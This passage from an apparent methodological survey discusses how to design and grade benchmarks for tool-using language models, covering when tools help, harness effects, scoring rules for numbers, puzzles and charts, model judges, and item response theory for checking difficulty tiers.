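Search helped a lot when one fact answered the question, and much less when the model had to combine several. On SQuAD v2, a model must recognise when a question has no answer, and Li, Song and colleagues suggest that extra search results interfered with this. Code did not improve the average maths score, probably because a model has to set the problem up correctly before a program can help.

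OpenAI's GPT-5.4 is an example of why tool-call logs matter. With tools, its score fell by 9.2 points on HotpotQA (46 of 500 questions) and by 8.4 points on Omni-MATH. But it averaged only 0.012 tool calls per question, or about 36 calls across all 3,000 questions, so tool results can't have caused those drops. The likelier causes are the longer instructions, the answer format that came with the tools, or chance. Models could also write up to 2,048 tokens (word pieces) without tools, while most could write up to 4,096 with them. A fair comparison would keep the instructions, answer format and token limit the same and change only whether the tools work.

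TIDE-Bench also scores the process. One measure is whether the final answer appears in, or closely overlaps with, the tools' output, which was true for 64% of SimpleQA answers and 26% of Omni-MATH answers. Another, tool efficiency, divides the score on each question by the number of tool calls and averages the results over questions with at least one call. This discourages pointless calls but also penalises necessary ones, because a correct answer that needs three calls in a row can score no more than a third of a point. Designers could divide by the number of calls in a worked solution instead.

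The team also tried to remove questions that reveal little about tool use. They ran a small model, Qwen3-4B, without tools and kept the 500 questions from each dataset on which it did worst. This cut HotpotQA from 7,405 questions to 500 and the time for one run from about two hours to eight minutes. Filtering like this is a good idea, but it seems to have gone wrong here. Qwen3-4B scored zero on the SQuAD v2 questions kept by the filter, yet 70% on the same questions in the main no-tool run. On MATH, which the team didn't cut, the model scored 49% in the filtering run and 94% in the main one. The most likely reason is that the team scored answers by matching text when filtering but used a model judge in the main experiment. If so, the filter kept many questions that the model could already solve but whose answers were hard to match.

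*SCIAGENT* (Ma, Gou and colleagues, 2024), an older paper, also found uneven gains. It gave models a library of 2,446 functions for 856 science, engineering and finance questions. With the library, GPT-4's score rose from 49.5% to 66.2%, with gains of 10 points in mathematics and 45 in electrical engineering and computer science. ChatGPT gained six points overall but did slightly worse in mathematics. Some of the functions contain a formula, such as Coulomb's law, so the library supplied knowledge as well as calculation, and the gains can't be credited to either alone.

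### Making a task need its tool

When2Tool, a benchmark from May 2026, tests whether a model can tell when it needs a tool (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*). It began with 15 small environments, each with its own tools, and later added three in which the model must make three linked calls. Its 2,700 test tasks are divided into three difficulty levels. A model should be able to do the easy tasks without the tool, but should almost always fail the hard ones without it.

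The environments fall into three groups, which a task writer can copy:

- *Size.* The method stays the same and the numbers grow, from 20 + 20 to the product of two numbers in the billions.
- *Knowledge.* Easy questions ask for the capital of France. Hard ones ask about invented places and treaties, so no model can know the answer without looking it up.
- *Length.* The model knows the rules but has to follow more steps, from printing 2 + 3 to tracing a program through 20 rounds of a loop.

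To check the difficulty levels, Sun and colleagues ran six open models without tools. On average, the models solved 69.4% of the easy tasks, 54.4% of the medium ones and 15.5% of the hard ones. The order is right, but the models were small or middling, and a stronger one would do better on the hard tasks. Some of the hard tasks also have well-known answers. One asks how many steps the number 27 takes to reach 1 under the Collatz rule (halve even numbers, triple odd ones and add 1), and many introductions to the topic give the answer, 111. Another asks whether 104729 is prime, and it is well known as the 10,000th prime. Tasks based on invented facts avoid this problem, at least until the tasks leak.

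The models called tools far more than they needed to. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Telling models that tools were expensive reduced calls on both easy and hard tasks. For every one-call reduction per task, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell by 17 points on easy tasks and 42 on hard ones.

One experiment separated recognizing the need for a tool from calling it. Sun and colleagues told the models to reason first about whether they needed a tool. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9% because it described tool calls but never made a valid one. Someone who saw only its final answers would probably conclude that it couldn't do the calculations.

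In another experiment, they trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity just before the answer to predict whether the model would fail without a tool. Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, the classifier ranked them correctly 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. They conclude that models have this information but fail to act on it. However, the tasks follow templates, so the classifier may partly have learned which templates are hard, which weakens the evidence.

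When2Tool's tasks have exact answers, so a program can mark them. Task writers should compute those answers with the tool the model will use. The coded word NWTPYE, with each letter shifted by 11, decodes to "CLIENT", but the paper's list of examples gives the answer as "CIPHER".

### Choosing from a catalogue of tools

When2Tool gives the model a few suitable tools, but real assistants often have dozens, many of them irrelevant. *TOOLMATH* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) builds its benchmark by splitting the written solutions of MATH problems into steps and turning each step into a small Python function. The model sees each function's name, description and inputs, but not its code. After checks that the functions matched their descriptions and that a model could solve each problem with them, 7,699 problems and 12,369 functions remained.

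Choi and colleagues pair each problem with three kinds of tool catalogue: the intended tools alone, the intended tools mixed with distractors, and distractors alone. They also control the number of distractors (5 to 50) and their similarity to the intended tools. Mixing in distractors makes it harder to choose the right tools, and the distractor-only catalogues test whether a model can recognize that no available tool fits.

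| Model | Intended tools only | With 5 distractors added | 5 distractors only | Problems with a tool call, intended tools only | Problems with a tool call, distractors only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.0% | 3.9% | 0.3% |
| Claude 4.6 | 98.4% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 65.6% | 15.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 57.9% | 55.3% | 49.8% | 86.4% | 67.2% |

GPT-5 scored 99.2% on ToolMATH and called a tool on about one problem in 26. For a model this strong, ToolMATH tests mathematics, and the score is no evidence about tool use either way. Claude 4.6 scored almost the same and used the tools on two thirds of the problems, but mostly avoided the distractor tools. Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, called tools on 93% of problems when none of the available tools suited, and scored 8.1%. Accuracy and the share of problems on which a model calls a tool are therefore both worth reporting.

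Choi and colleagues also report accuracy separately for problems with and without a tool call, but these figures may not be reliable. For GPT-4o mini with distractors only, they are 40.8% and 39.7%, while its overall accuracy is 49.8%, and an average can't be higher than both of its parts.

The overall score can also stay stable while the set of problems a model solves changes. Adding distractor tools to the intended ones barely changed Qwen2.5-7B's overall score (59.6% to 60.6%), but the model failed about one in ten of the problems it had solved before and solved others it had failed.

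The intended tools mattered more on longer problems. With them, GPT-4o mini solved 83% of four-step problems and 60% of six-step problems, compared with 86% and 45% without any tools. There are too few problems beyond seven steps for the scores to mean much. Choi and colleagues also made a harder set of 329 problems on which the automatically extracted tools had failed, with 362 functions written by people. Tools made a much larger difference on this set, so it is the better example for a designer to follow.

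### Chains of calls

*ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) contains 485 tasks that need several tool calls, with later calls depending on earlier ones, and people have checked the answers. The model has Google Search and Python for 198 of the tasks and eleven tools, including weather records, share prices and a calculator, for the other 287.

ToolComp's distinguishing feature is its step labels. A model wrote a plan and then each call in turn. A person marked every step as correct or incorrect and rewrote the incorrect ones, and the model continued from the corrected version. This produced 1,731 labels. Nath and colleagues then tested models on solving the tasks and on choosing the better of an incorrect step and its correction, where guessing would be right half the time.

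The models are from 2024, and the best of them, OpenAI's o1-preview, solved 61.8% of the tasks and picked the better step 80.2% of the time. Models that solved more tasks were not always better at picking steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 58.0% of tasks and picked the better step 66.5% of the time, while Llama 3.1 405B solved 46.2% and picked the better step 71.6% of the time. Llama sometimes stopped early or wrote calls in the wrong format, which would make it fail whole tasks but would not matter when it only had to compare two steps, so its final score alone would understate its reasoning.

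Labels like these take a lot of work because a person has to follow every step. A new suite can reduce the work by labeling only the tasks that a strong model fails, where the information is most useful.

### Fixed tools or the live web

When2Tool runs entirely on one machine, and its tools always return the same reply to the same call, so anyone can repeat a test exactly. But its look-up tools are unrealistically helpful. For example, a query for the year of an invented treaty returns the year itself. This tests a model's decision to look something up, but barely tests search skills such as choosing terms, reading long pages and noticing when two pages disagree.

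Tasks on the live web test all of that, but the web changes. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (December 2025) reports that CORE-Bench, in which agents must reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data, had to drop a task because a dataset was no longer at its old address. It also points out that tasks get harder as more websites add tests to keep out automated visitors. Agents may also find the benchmark's answers online. A question about a web page may not require browsing at all, since models without tools solved some of GAIA's browsing questions from memory.

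A compromise is to save the pages a task needs, add plenty of irrelevant ones, and let the model search the collection. TIDE-Bench does roughly this for its factual questions, with a local copy of Wikipedia, and uses Microsoft's Bing for other tasks. The invented suite could use a saved collection for its science questions and keep a few extra tasks on the live web. Scores on those extra tasks would be reported separately and left out of comparisons between years.

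### The same model in different harnesses

Even with fixed tasks and tools, the harness affects the score. The best-known evidence comes from Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), which ran nine models on nine benchmarks, 21,730 runs in all, for about $40,000. The leaderboard's home page now lists 26,597 runs, but the team has paused adding new models in order to study reliability.

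The team tried Anthropic's models in several harnesses on the hardest version of CORE-Bench, which has 45 tasks. CORE-Agent was written for this benchmark, the generalist agent is meant to work on any benchmark, and Claude Code is Anthropic's coding program. The scores and costs come from the leaderboard's *CORE-Bench Hard*, *Claude Code* and *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* pages.

| Model | Harness | Tasks solved | Cost of the run | Cost per solved task |
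|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code | 35 (77.8%) | $87 | $2.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | CORE-Agent | 19 (42.2%) | $169 | $8.89 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Generalist agent | 15 (33.3%) | $127 | $8.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Code | 19 (42.2%) | $332 | $17.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | CORE-Agent | 23 (51.1%) | $412 | $17.93 |

In CORE-Agent the older model, Opus 4.1, came out slightly ahead of Opus 4.5. In Claude Code the newer model solved nearly twice as many tasks. Each row is a single run, so a gap of four tasks could easily be luck, but a gap of 16 is hard to explain that way. (These are the automatic scores. After the team corrected the grading by hand, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code reached 95%.)

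The harness can also change the gap in scores between difficulty tiers. According to the *GAIA Benchmark* page, Claude 3.7 Sonnet at high reasoning effort solved 68%, 64% and 58% of the questions at Levels 1, 2 and 3 in the generalist agent harness, a gap of 10 points between the easiest and hardest levels. In another harness it solved 45%, 34% and 23%, a gap of 22 points, though the two runs cost about the same ($122 and $114).

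Other comparisons found smaller effects on accuracy. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites Opus 4.5's scores on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair, as 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found gaps of no more than eight points between harnesses for the same model, most of them within the margin of error, although tokens per solved task differed by up to 40 times. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, found no advantage for Claude Code with Opus 4.5, or for OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, over METR's usual, simpler harnesses.

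The CORE-Bench team offers two guesses about the large gap it found. Anthropic may have tuned the newer models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, may hold back stronger ones. METR's result counts somewhat against the first guess, since such tuning should have helped Opus 4.5 there too. If the second guess is right, a harness matters most when it suits the model badly, and a designer can reduce that risk by keeping instructions short.

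The harness's effect on rankings also varies by benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how similarly the same models rank in different harnesses, with 1 meaning full agreement. Agreement was 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard and 0.15 for Online Mind2Web, a test of using websites, though the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 0.58. The high figure for CORE-Bench is compatible with the surprise over Opus 4.5, because one model can jump while a ranking of many models stays mostly the same. The paper recommends running models in several harnesses to judge the models themselves. If people will use one model and harness together, testing that pair is enough.

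The invented suite's designers could use one simple harness for the main scores, publish the harness's code, and run the best few models in a second harness to see whether their order changes. They should also record tokens and cost, because two systems with the same score can differ widely in both.

Benchmark designers should also test the harness and the grading program together. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open models on 642 coding tasks in three harnesses. In two of the harnesses, the agent and the grader used different versions of Node, a program for running JavaScript. In 13 attempts, the agent rebuilt part of the software with its version of Node, and the grader crashed.

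## Grading calculations, plots and logic answers

In the invented suite, a calculation task ends in a number, a logic task in a completed puzzle, a science question in a few words or a chosen option, and a plotting task in a picture. Each kind of answer needs its own scoring rule, and each rule leads to different grading errors.

### Numbers

Before comparing an answer with the key, a program should normalise both, which means putting them in the same form, for example without commas. In GAIA, Mialon and colleagues normalise numbers, text and lists differently. They also tell the model to write numbers without commas or units, and text without articles or abbreviations, unless the question asks otherwise. Normalisation also helps when a key doesn't follow its question's instructions. GAIA's question about the two astronauts asks for commas in large numbers, but the printed key is "White;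 5876", so without normalisation a model that followed the instruction would lose the mark.

Normalising an answer can't show which unit was meant, because a bare 12 could mean 12%, 12 km or 12 miles. The simplest fix is to state the unit and rounding in the question and ask for only the number.

The tolerance is how far an answer may be from the key. *AIDABench* (Yang, Lei and colleagues, 2026), a set of 603 tasks on office data, accepts numbers that match after rounding, but allows differences of only about 10^-6 between spreadsheets. The choice of tolerance can decide whether an answer passes. Suppose a task asks what £1,000 grows to in ten years at 3.7% interest, added once a year. The key is £1,438.09.

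| Model's answer | How the model got it | Error | 1% tolerance | 0.5% tolerance | 0.1% tolerance | Exact to the penny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1,438 | rounded the final answer to whole pounds | 0.007% | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| £1,440 | rounded the growth factor to 1.44 too early | 0.13% | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| £1,446.91 | added the interest monthly | 0.6% | pass | fail | fail | fail |

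Numeric answers need a tolerance because an exact match rejects correct answers that were rounded, but a tolerance as wide as 1% can also accept the result of misreading the question. Task writers can calculate the answers that likely mistakes would produce and choose a tolerance that excludes them. A tolerance of 0.1% seems fair for a model with a code interpreter, which has no reason to round intermediate results.

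A percentage tolerance doesn't suit every task. For the digit-sum question, a 1% tolerance would accept any count from 54,700 to 55,804, although only 55,252 is correct. If the correct answer is zero, a percentage tolerance allows no error. Each task therefore needs its own tolerance, stored with its answer key.

### Logic puzzles

A puzzle might ask which of five people lives in which of five houses. A designer can give one mark for a complete solution, or a fifth of a mark for each person placed in the right house. A model that assigns the houses at random gets one person right on average, so its average score under the partial rule is 20%. It would find the complete solution only about once in 120 tries.

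Giving partial credit can reverse a ranking. Suppose that, on ten such puzzles, Model A solves four completely and guesses at random on the other six, while Model B always places three of the five people correctly but never solves a whole puzzle. If only complete solutions earn marks, A scores 40% and B scores 0%, but with partial credit B scores 60% and A about 52%.

For logic puzzles whose clues depend on one another, complete solutions are a better main score than partial credit, because a model that has understood the clues should get everything right. Partial credit is still useful when no model can finish the puzzles, since it may show which one came closest. In both cases, the grading program should check the answer against the clues instead of a stored solution, because a puzzle may have a second solution that its author missed.

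### Science questions

Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark, but models can guess. With four options, a model that can solve 60% of the questions and guesses the rest scores about 70%, and a model that can solve 40% scores about 55%. Guessing shrinks the gap between them from 20 points to 15. Subtracting 25 points from each score and dividing by 0.75 recovers the share of questions each model can solve, but only if the guesses are random. A model that can rule out two wrong options will guess right half the time, so the correction would overstate how many questions it can solve.

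Luck matters most in cells with few questions. On ten four-option questions, a model guessing at random has an 8% chance of getting at least five right. Mialon and colleagues add that a model can reach the right option through wrong reasoning, which makes it harder to tell whether the model saw the question in training.

Short free answers nearly remove guessing, but they are harder to match to the answer key. If the key is "Marie Curie", an exact match rejects "Curie". A rule that looks for the key anywhere in the answer accepts "either Marie Curie or Lise Meitner". Token F1, a measure of shared words, gives "Curie" 0.67 and "Pierre Curie" 0.5, so the wrong person gets half credit.

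In TIDE-Bench, Li, Song and colleagues record all three measures but use a model judge to decide whether the answer is correct. The choice of grader can change a score a lot, as Qwen3-4B's two very different results on MATH suggest. In AIDABench, the judge for written answers agreed with experts more than 95% of the time. Designers can reduce the need for a judge by listing accepted variants in the answer key and using the judge only when none matches.

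### Plots: running the code and comparing the data

In a plotting task, the model usually writes a program, most often with Python's Matplotlib library, and the harness runs it. The simplest check is whether the program runs and draws something. *VisCodeBench* (Nguyen, Elton and colleagues, 2026) used 2,672 requests based on course notebooks, scientific papers and the website Our World in Data. Two strong systems, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5, produced a chart for nearly every request. A small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, did so for 60% to 76% of requests, depending on their source. This check can therefore still identify weak models, but it no longer distinguishes between strong ones.

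To check the contents of the charts, Nguyen and colleagues replaced the library's drawing functions with versions that also record every point drawn. Their program scales the points to a range from 0 to 1, pairs each series with one in the reference chart, and calculates a similarity score. Earlier benchmarks often required an exact match, so one misplaced point could fail a whole chart. The highest score was 0.81, by Claude Code with Opus 4.7 on the charts from papers. The same system scored 0.69 on Our World in Data. If a grader scales each chart to its own range, a chart whose values are all a thousand times too large looks correct, so the grader should also compare the original ranges.

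The wording of the request affects this score a lot. On the course notebooks, Codex with GPT-5 scored 0.61 with the original human requests and 0.87 with more explicit ones written by GPT-5. When the grader compares answers with a single reference, a model loses points for reasonable choices that the request left open. Task writers should specify everything the grader will compare, such as which columns to use, how to group them and how many bars a histogram has.

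Nguyen and colleagues also asked two experts to rate how well 200 charts matched their references. One expert's ratings had a correlation of 0.56 with the automatic score, and the other's 0.42. The experts saw only the pictures and tended to give higher ratings than the program did. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that people miss small errors in crowded charts. That is plausible, but a fault in how the program pairs series would also lower the correlation.

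### Plots: comparing images

Comparing images directly works poorly for grading charts. Standard measures such as SSIM, which compares local patterns of brightness, were made for photographs. A harmless switch of font or color may change more pixels than a bar of the wrong height. *ChartJudgeBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows charts with obvious faults that score well on SSIM, on four other image measures and on rules that compare code.

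Ai, Miao and colleagues (2026) use image measures in *SciVisAgentBench*, a set of 108 scientific visualization tasks such as drawing molecules and three-dimensional scans, but only where the camera, lighting and background are fixed. They dropped a measure that compared the model's script with a reference script because working and faulty scripts often got similar scores.

### What a model judge adds to plot grading

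A model judge can check a chart image against the request, so it can catch errors that don't appear in the plotted data. In AIDABench, 83.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's failures on chart tasks came from garbled non-English text, which would not change the plotted data.

The best-known plotting benchmark, MatPlotBench, has used a model as judge from the start. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) wrote its 100 tasks for *MatPlotAgent* and had GPT-4V compare each model-made chart with a reference, scoring the resemblance from 0 to 100, with 0 for a blank picture. To test the judge, they drew 25 tasks at random 100 times and correlated its average score with the human raters' average across the draws. The correlation was 0.88 for GPT-4's charts and 0.84 for GPT-3.5's. Averaging does not inflate these figures, because it narrows the spread of both sets of scores equally. But the draws reuse the same 100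 tasks, so the tiny p-values reported with the correlations mean little.

Other researchers have since changed how MatPlotBench is graded, so two scores on it may not be comparable. *CoDA* (2025) averages one score for the code and one for the picture, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. *When Visual Critique Helps and Hurts* (Yang, 2026) graded one set of charts on resemblance to the reference and on meeting the request. GPT-5.4 gave them 64 and 79, while GPT-4o gave them 67 and 85.

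Newer benchmarks grade charts on several criteria, and the weights determine how high a neat chart with wrong data can score. The judges in *From Pixel to Coding* (2026) award up to 20 points for each of five criteria, only one of which is the data, so a chart with entirely wrong data could still get 80 out of 100. AIDABench gives 70% of the marks for correctness and 30% for readability. *PlotGen-Bench* (2026) reports how often the code runs, then uses GPT-4o to give seven scores, including chart type, proportions and color. *IChart2Code* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) scores the data, appearance and interaction of interactive charts separately, so a good appearance can't make up for wrong data.

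Zhang and colleagues also counted the errors in 1,508 interactive charts written by four models. Of these, 19.1% failed to run. Among the rest, 25.8% had at least one data error and 41.3% had at least one error of appearance, most often wrong or missing text. *Beyond Static Charts* (2026) lists invented column names, wrong totals and wrong filters as likely causes of the data errors. Yang found charts that looked right but were wrong, such as a stacked bar chart that contradicted its own table.

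### How closely model judges agree with people

Several teams have compared judges with human raters. *Drawing Pandas* (2024) and *VegaChat* (2026) tested judges with and without a reference chart. Zhang and colleagues compared a general judge with one that uses a checklist written for each task. *Aligned Multi-View Scripts for Universal Chart-to-Code Generation* (2026) and *Aligning Text, Code, and Vision* (2026) each validated the judge used in its experiments.

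| Study | Human raters | What the judge did | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Drawing Pandas* | one | compared the chart with the request | 0.85 |
| *Drawing Pandas* | one | compared the chart with the reference | 0.66 |
| *VegaChat* | three per chart | compared the chart with the reference, as in MatPlotBench | 0.73 |
| *VegaChat* | three per chart | scored the chart without a reference | 0.46 |
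| *Aligned Multi-View Scripts* | three | scored similarity on six criteria | 0.74 |
| *Aligning Text, Code, and Vision* | two | scored the correctness of the chart | 0.88 |
| Zhang and colleagues | three | gave one overall score for the data | 0.79 |
| Zhang and colleagues | three | marked a checklist for the data | 0.95 |

*Drawing Pandas* and *VegaChat* seem to disagree about whether a reference helps the judge, probably because their human raters answered different questions. The rater for *Drawing Pandas* assessed whether a chart followed the request, while those for *VegaChat* assessed how well it matched the reference. In both papers, the judge agreed most closely with people when it was asked the same question they were.

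The checklist is the clearest improvement because Zhang and colleagues tested both methods with the same judge model and the same 200 charts. With the checklist, the judge's average error on the data score fell from 16.8 points to 6.6. But people still disagreed with 23% of the judge's passes on data items, compared with 6% on appearance items.

People don't fully agree with one another either, which limits how well any judge can do. In *Code2Figure* (2026), where models draw diagrams of research methods, the judge agreed with researchers on 91% of items about faithfulness and 78% of items about visual quality. The researchers agreed with each other on 84% and 78%, respectively. Ai and colleagues found that three judge models, each run several times, agreed with one another more (0.82 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement) than 12 human experts did (0.67). Judges that agree could still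 all miss the same error.

A correlation can also fail to show that a judge is too generous or too strict. Wu and colleagues asked 26 models to accept or reject reproduced charts that five experts had already labeled. The two best models were almost equally accurate, but one was too generous and the other too strict.

| Judge | Verdicts that were right | Correct charts it rejected | Faulty charts it accepted |
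|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.6% | 6% | 42% |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.3% | 35% | 16% |

Newer judges may do better. Gemini 3 Pro did much better at choosing the better of two charts (95.0% correct), but it had also generated the faulty versions, which may have helped it. Some weaker judges ignored the charts. DeepSeek-VL picked whichever came first 99.9% of the time, so designers who use paired comparisons should run each pair in both orders.

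For the invented suite, a program could check the plotted data, while a judge uses a checklist to grade the labels, chart type and legibility of the text. A chart would have to pass both checks. The judge would then have less influence over the data, which it grades least reliably.

### Crashes, timeouts and answers in the wrong format

Some runs produce nothing to grade, and Yang's rerun of MatPlotBench shows how much the results depend on how those runs are counted. GPT-5.4-mini attempted the 100 tasks by answering directly, by reasoning step by step first, and as an agent that inspects and repairs its own charts.

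| | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a final chart | 95 | 93 | 100 |
| Average score, missing charts left out | 69.7 | 72.5 | 71.6 |
| Average score, missing charts count as zero | 66.2 | 66.7 | 71.6 |

Step-by-step reasoning ranks first when missing charts are left out of the average, although it failed to deliver a chart seven times. In VisCodeBench, Nguyen and colleagues also calculate readability only for charts that exist. On the Our World in Data requests, GPT-OSS-20B scored 4.66 out of 5 for readability but produced charts for only 60% of the tasks. LIDA, a charting system running on GPT-5, scored 4.60 and produced charts for 79%. Dividing the total score by the full number of tasks prevents a system from ranking higher because its missing charts were left out.

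The cause of the failure should decide the mark:

- A program that crashes, or a model that runs out of time or tool calls, gets zero, because the user would have received nothing. Designers should still report how often this happens. In AIDABench, the limit of 20 rounds accounted for 38% of DeepSeek-V3.2's failures on written questions, and a higher limit might have changed its score.
- If the harness, the search engine or the grader breaks down, the designers should repeat the run. The mismatched software versions in SWE-Bench Pro V2 are an example. If the fault persists, they should drop the task for every model.
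- If the judge returns no verdict, they should ask it again and leave the model's answer as it is.
- For an answer in the wrong format, a written extraction rule should apply to all models. If the rule finds no answer, the task counts as failed, and the number of format failures appears beside the score. Rescuing answers by hand for one model would be unfair to the others.

### Comparing scores across categories

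When each category has its own grader, a score difference between two categories may come from the graders. AIDABench gives partial credit for charts but marks written answers and spreadsheets as right or wrong. On a single run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about the same on written questions (68.6%) and charts (67.7%), while Qwen3-30B, a much weaker model, scored 35.4% and 47.6%. Qwen3-30B may be better at charts, but a bad chart can also get partial credit for readable labels, while a wrong number gets none. TIDE-Bench has a similar problem, because its judge rates experiment plans from 1 to 5 and customer-service conversations from 0 to 5.

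To work out the size of the effect, suppose a model truly solves 60% of the tasks in every category of the invented suite.

| Category | Grading rule | Reported score |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | a tolerance that makes no mistakes | 60% |
| Science questions | four options, with blind guessing | 70% |
| Logic | complete solutions only | 60% |
| Logic | partial credit for five houses, with random guessing | 68% |
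| Plotting | a judge with Gemini 3 Pro's error rates | 73% |
| Plotting | a judge with GPT-5.2's error rates | 45% |

Depending on the judge, a reader would conclude that the model is either best or worst at plotting. Grading format can also make two benchmarks appear to test the same ability. Comparing two models within one category is safer because the same grader scores both, although a judge may favor charts from its own family of models. Yang lists this possible bias as a limitation of using GPT-5.4 to grade GPT-5.4-mini.

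To compare categories, the designers need people to grade a sample from each one and estimate how often the automatic grader errs. They can then correct the score by subtracting the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts, and dividing the result by the difference between the shares of right and wrong answers it accepts. For the judge with Gemini 3 Pro's error rates, the corrected score is (73 − 42) / (94 − 42), or about 60%, which is the true figure. A small sample makes the correction imprecise. If people grade 60 charts and 24 of them are faulty, the judge's estimated rate of false acceptance rises by about four points for each additional faulty chart it accepts.

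## Testing the tiers against results

Once models have tried the tasks and a grader has marked the answers, a suite's designers can check the difficulty tiers they chose beforehand. The results form a table with a row for each model, a column for each task, and a right or wrong answer in each cell. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, uses such a table to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty. The estimated difficulties often differ unexpectedly from the tiers. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026), a guide to writing command-line tasks, warns that a task its author thought hard may turn out to be easy, or the reverse.

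### The one-parameter model

The simplest version, also known as the Rasch model, gives each model one number for ability and each task one number for difficulty, on the same scale. The chance that a model solves a task depends only on the difference between the two:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of solving the task. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by e, or about 2.7. Adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty leaves these chances unchanged, so the scale has no natural zero, and researchers usually set the average ability to zero.

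Suppose a model of ability 0.5 attempts two tasks from the invented suite. The tier 1 task has a fitted difficulty of 0.8, so ability minus difficulty is −0.3 and the chance of success is 1 / (1 + 1.35), or 43%. The tier 2 task has a fitted difficulty of −0.2, so the difference is 0.7 and the chance of success is 1 / (1 + 0.50), or 67%. The model is more likely to solve the tier 2 task, so the labels are in the wrong order. This is true for every model, because in this formula a task with a lower difficulty is always easier.

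Multiple-choice questions need an allowance for guessing. With four options, the chance of success becomes 25% plus 75% of the figure from the formula, so a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty succeeds 62.5% of the time.

A program fits the model by finding the abilities and difficulties that make the observed table most likely. Suppose three language models have abilities of −1, 0.5 and 2. If two of them solve a task, its best-fitting difficulty is about −0.4, the value at which the formula predicts two successes on average. If only one solves it, the difficulty is about 1.4, regardless of which one it is.

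That is a weakness, because a task that only the weakest model solves probably has something wrong with it. The two-parameter model therefore adds a discrimination parameter, which measures how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. If a task's discrimination is zero, strong and weak models are equally likely to solve it. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) cautions that the one-parameter model treats all tasks as equally discriminating, an assumption that may not hold in complex tests.

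Neither version can estimate the difficulty of a task that every model solves or every model fails, because any low enough difficulty fits the first result and any high enough difficulty fits the second. For this reason, *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) left out the security tasks that none of its models could solve. In a tiered suite, most of the unsolved tasks will be in the hardest tier, where designers most want to know whether a task is hard or broken.

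### What a failure rate leaves out

The share of models that fail a task is easier to calculate than a fitted difficulty, but it depends on which models tried the task. Suppose ten weak models of ability −1 try one task, ten strong models of ability 1 try another, and half of each group succeeds. Both tasks have a failure rate of 50%, but their fitted difficulties are −1 and 1. Tables of agent results have many missing entries because the runs are expensive. Liu and colleagues had results for only 51% of their combinations of model and task. They estimated how long people would need for software and security tasks. The estimates based on failure rates were too low, and the estimates based on fitted difficulty were closer.

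The advantage is smaller when every model tries every task equally often. In the one-parameter model, difficulty then depends only on the number of successes, so the fit puts the tasks in the same order as their failure rates but changes the distances between them. For a group of models that all have an ability of 0, tasks with failure rates of 50% and 60% differ in difficulty by 0.4 units, and tasks with failure rates of 89% and 99% differ by 2.5 units. A designer who has a full table and only wants to know which tasks are in the wrong tier can start with the failure rates.

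### Checking the invented suite

The models should differ widely in ability. If they are all strong, they will solve nearly all the easy tasks, and it will be hard to tell which of those tasks are easier. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, chose 12 models for their benchmarks without tools. They divided a public leaderboard into ten bands, picked one model at random from each, and added one from the top and one from the bottom. The models had between 1.7 billion and 397 billion parameters.

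Twelve models are enough to compare the difficulty of tiers but not of single tasks. A run is most informative when the model has a 50% chance of success. Even if all 12 models had that chance, one run each would give a standard error of 0.58 for a task's difficulty and 0.82 for the difference between two tasks. The two mislabeled tasks above are only 1.0 apart, so 12 runs of each could not establish that their labels are in the wrong order. The average difficulty of 40 tasks has a standard error of only about 0.1.

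Running each model eight times would cut the standard error of a single task to 0.2 only if eight runs of one model were as informative as single runs of eight models. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that repeated runs reduce noise without adding independent test-takers. A model with an odd weakness will have it on all eight runs.

Checking the tiers with twelve models on 240 tasks would take 2,880 runs. Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues (2026) spent about $10,000 running five agents once on each of 1,970 professional and scientific tasks for *Messier*, a collection of agent results. That is about a dollar a run, so the check would cost about $2,900, though the strongest models would cost more.

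The designers of the invented suite then sort the 240 tasks by fitted difficulty and divide the list into groups the same sizes as the tiers.

| Writers' tier (invented suite) | Among the 120 easiest | Among the middle 80 | Among the 40 hardest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 92 | 24 | 4 | 120 |
| Tier 2 | 24 | 40 | 16 | 80 |
| Tier 3 | 4 | 16 | 20 | 40 |

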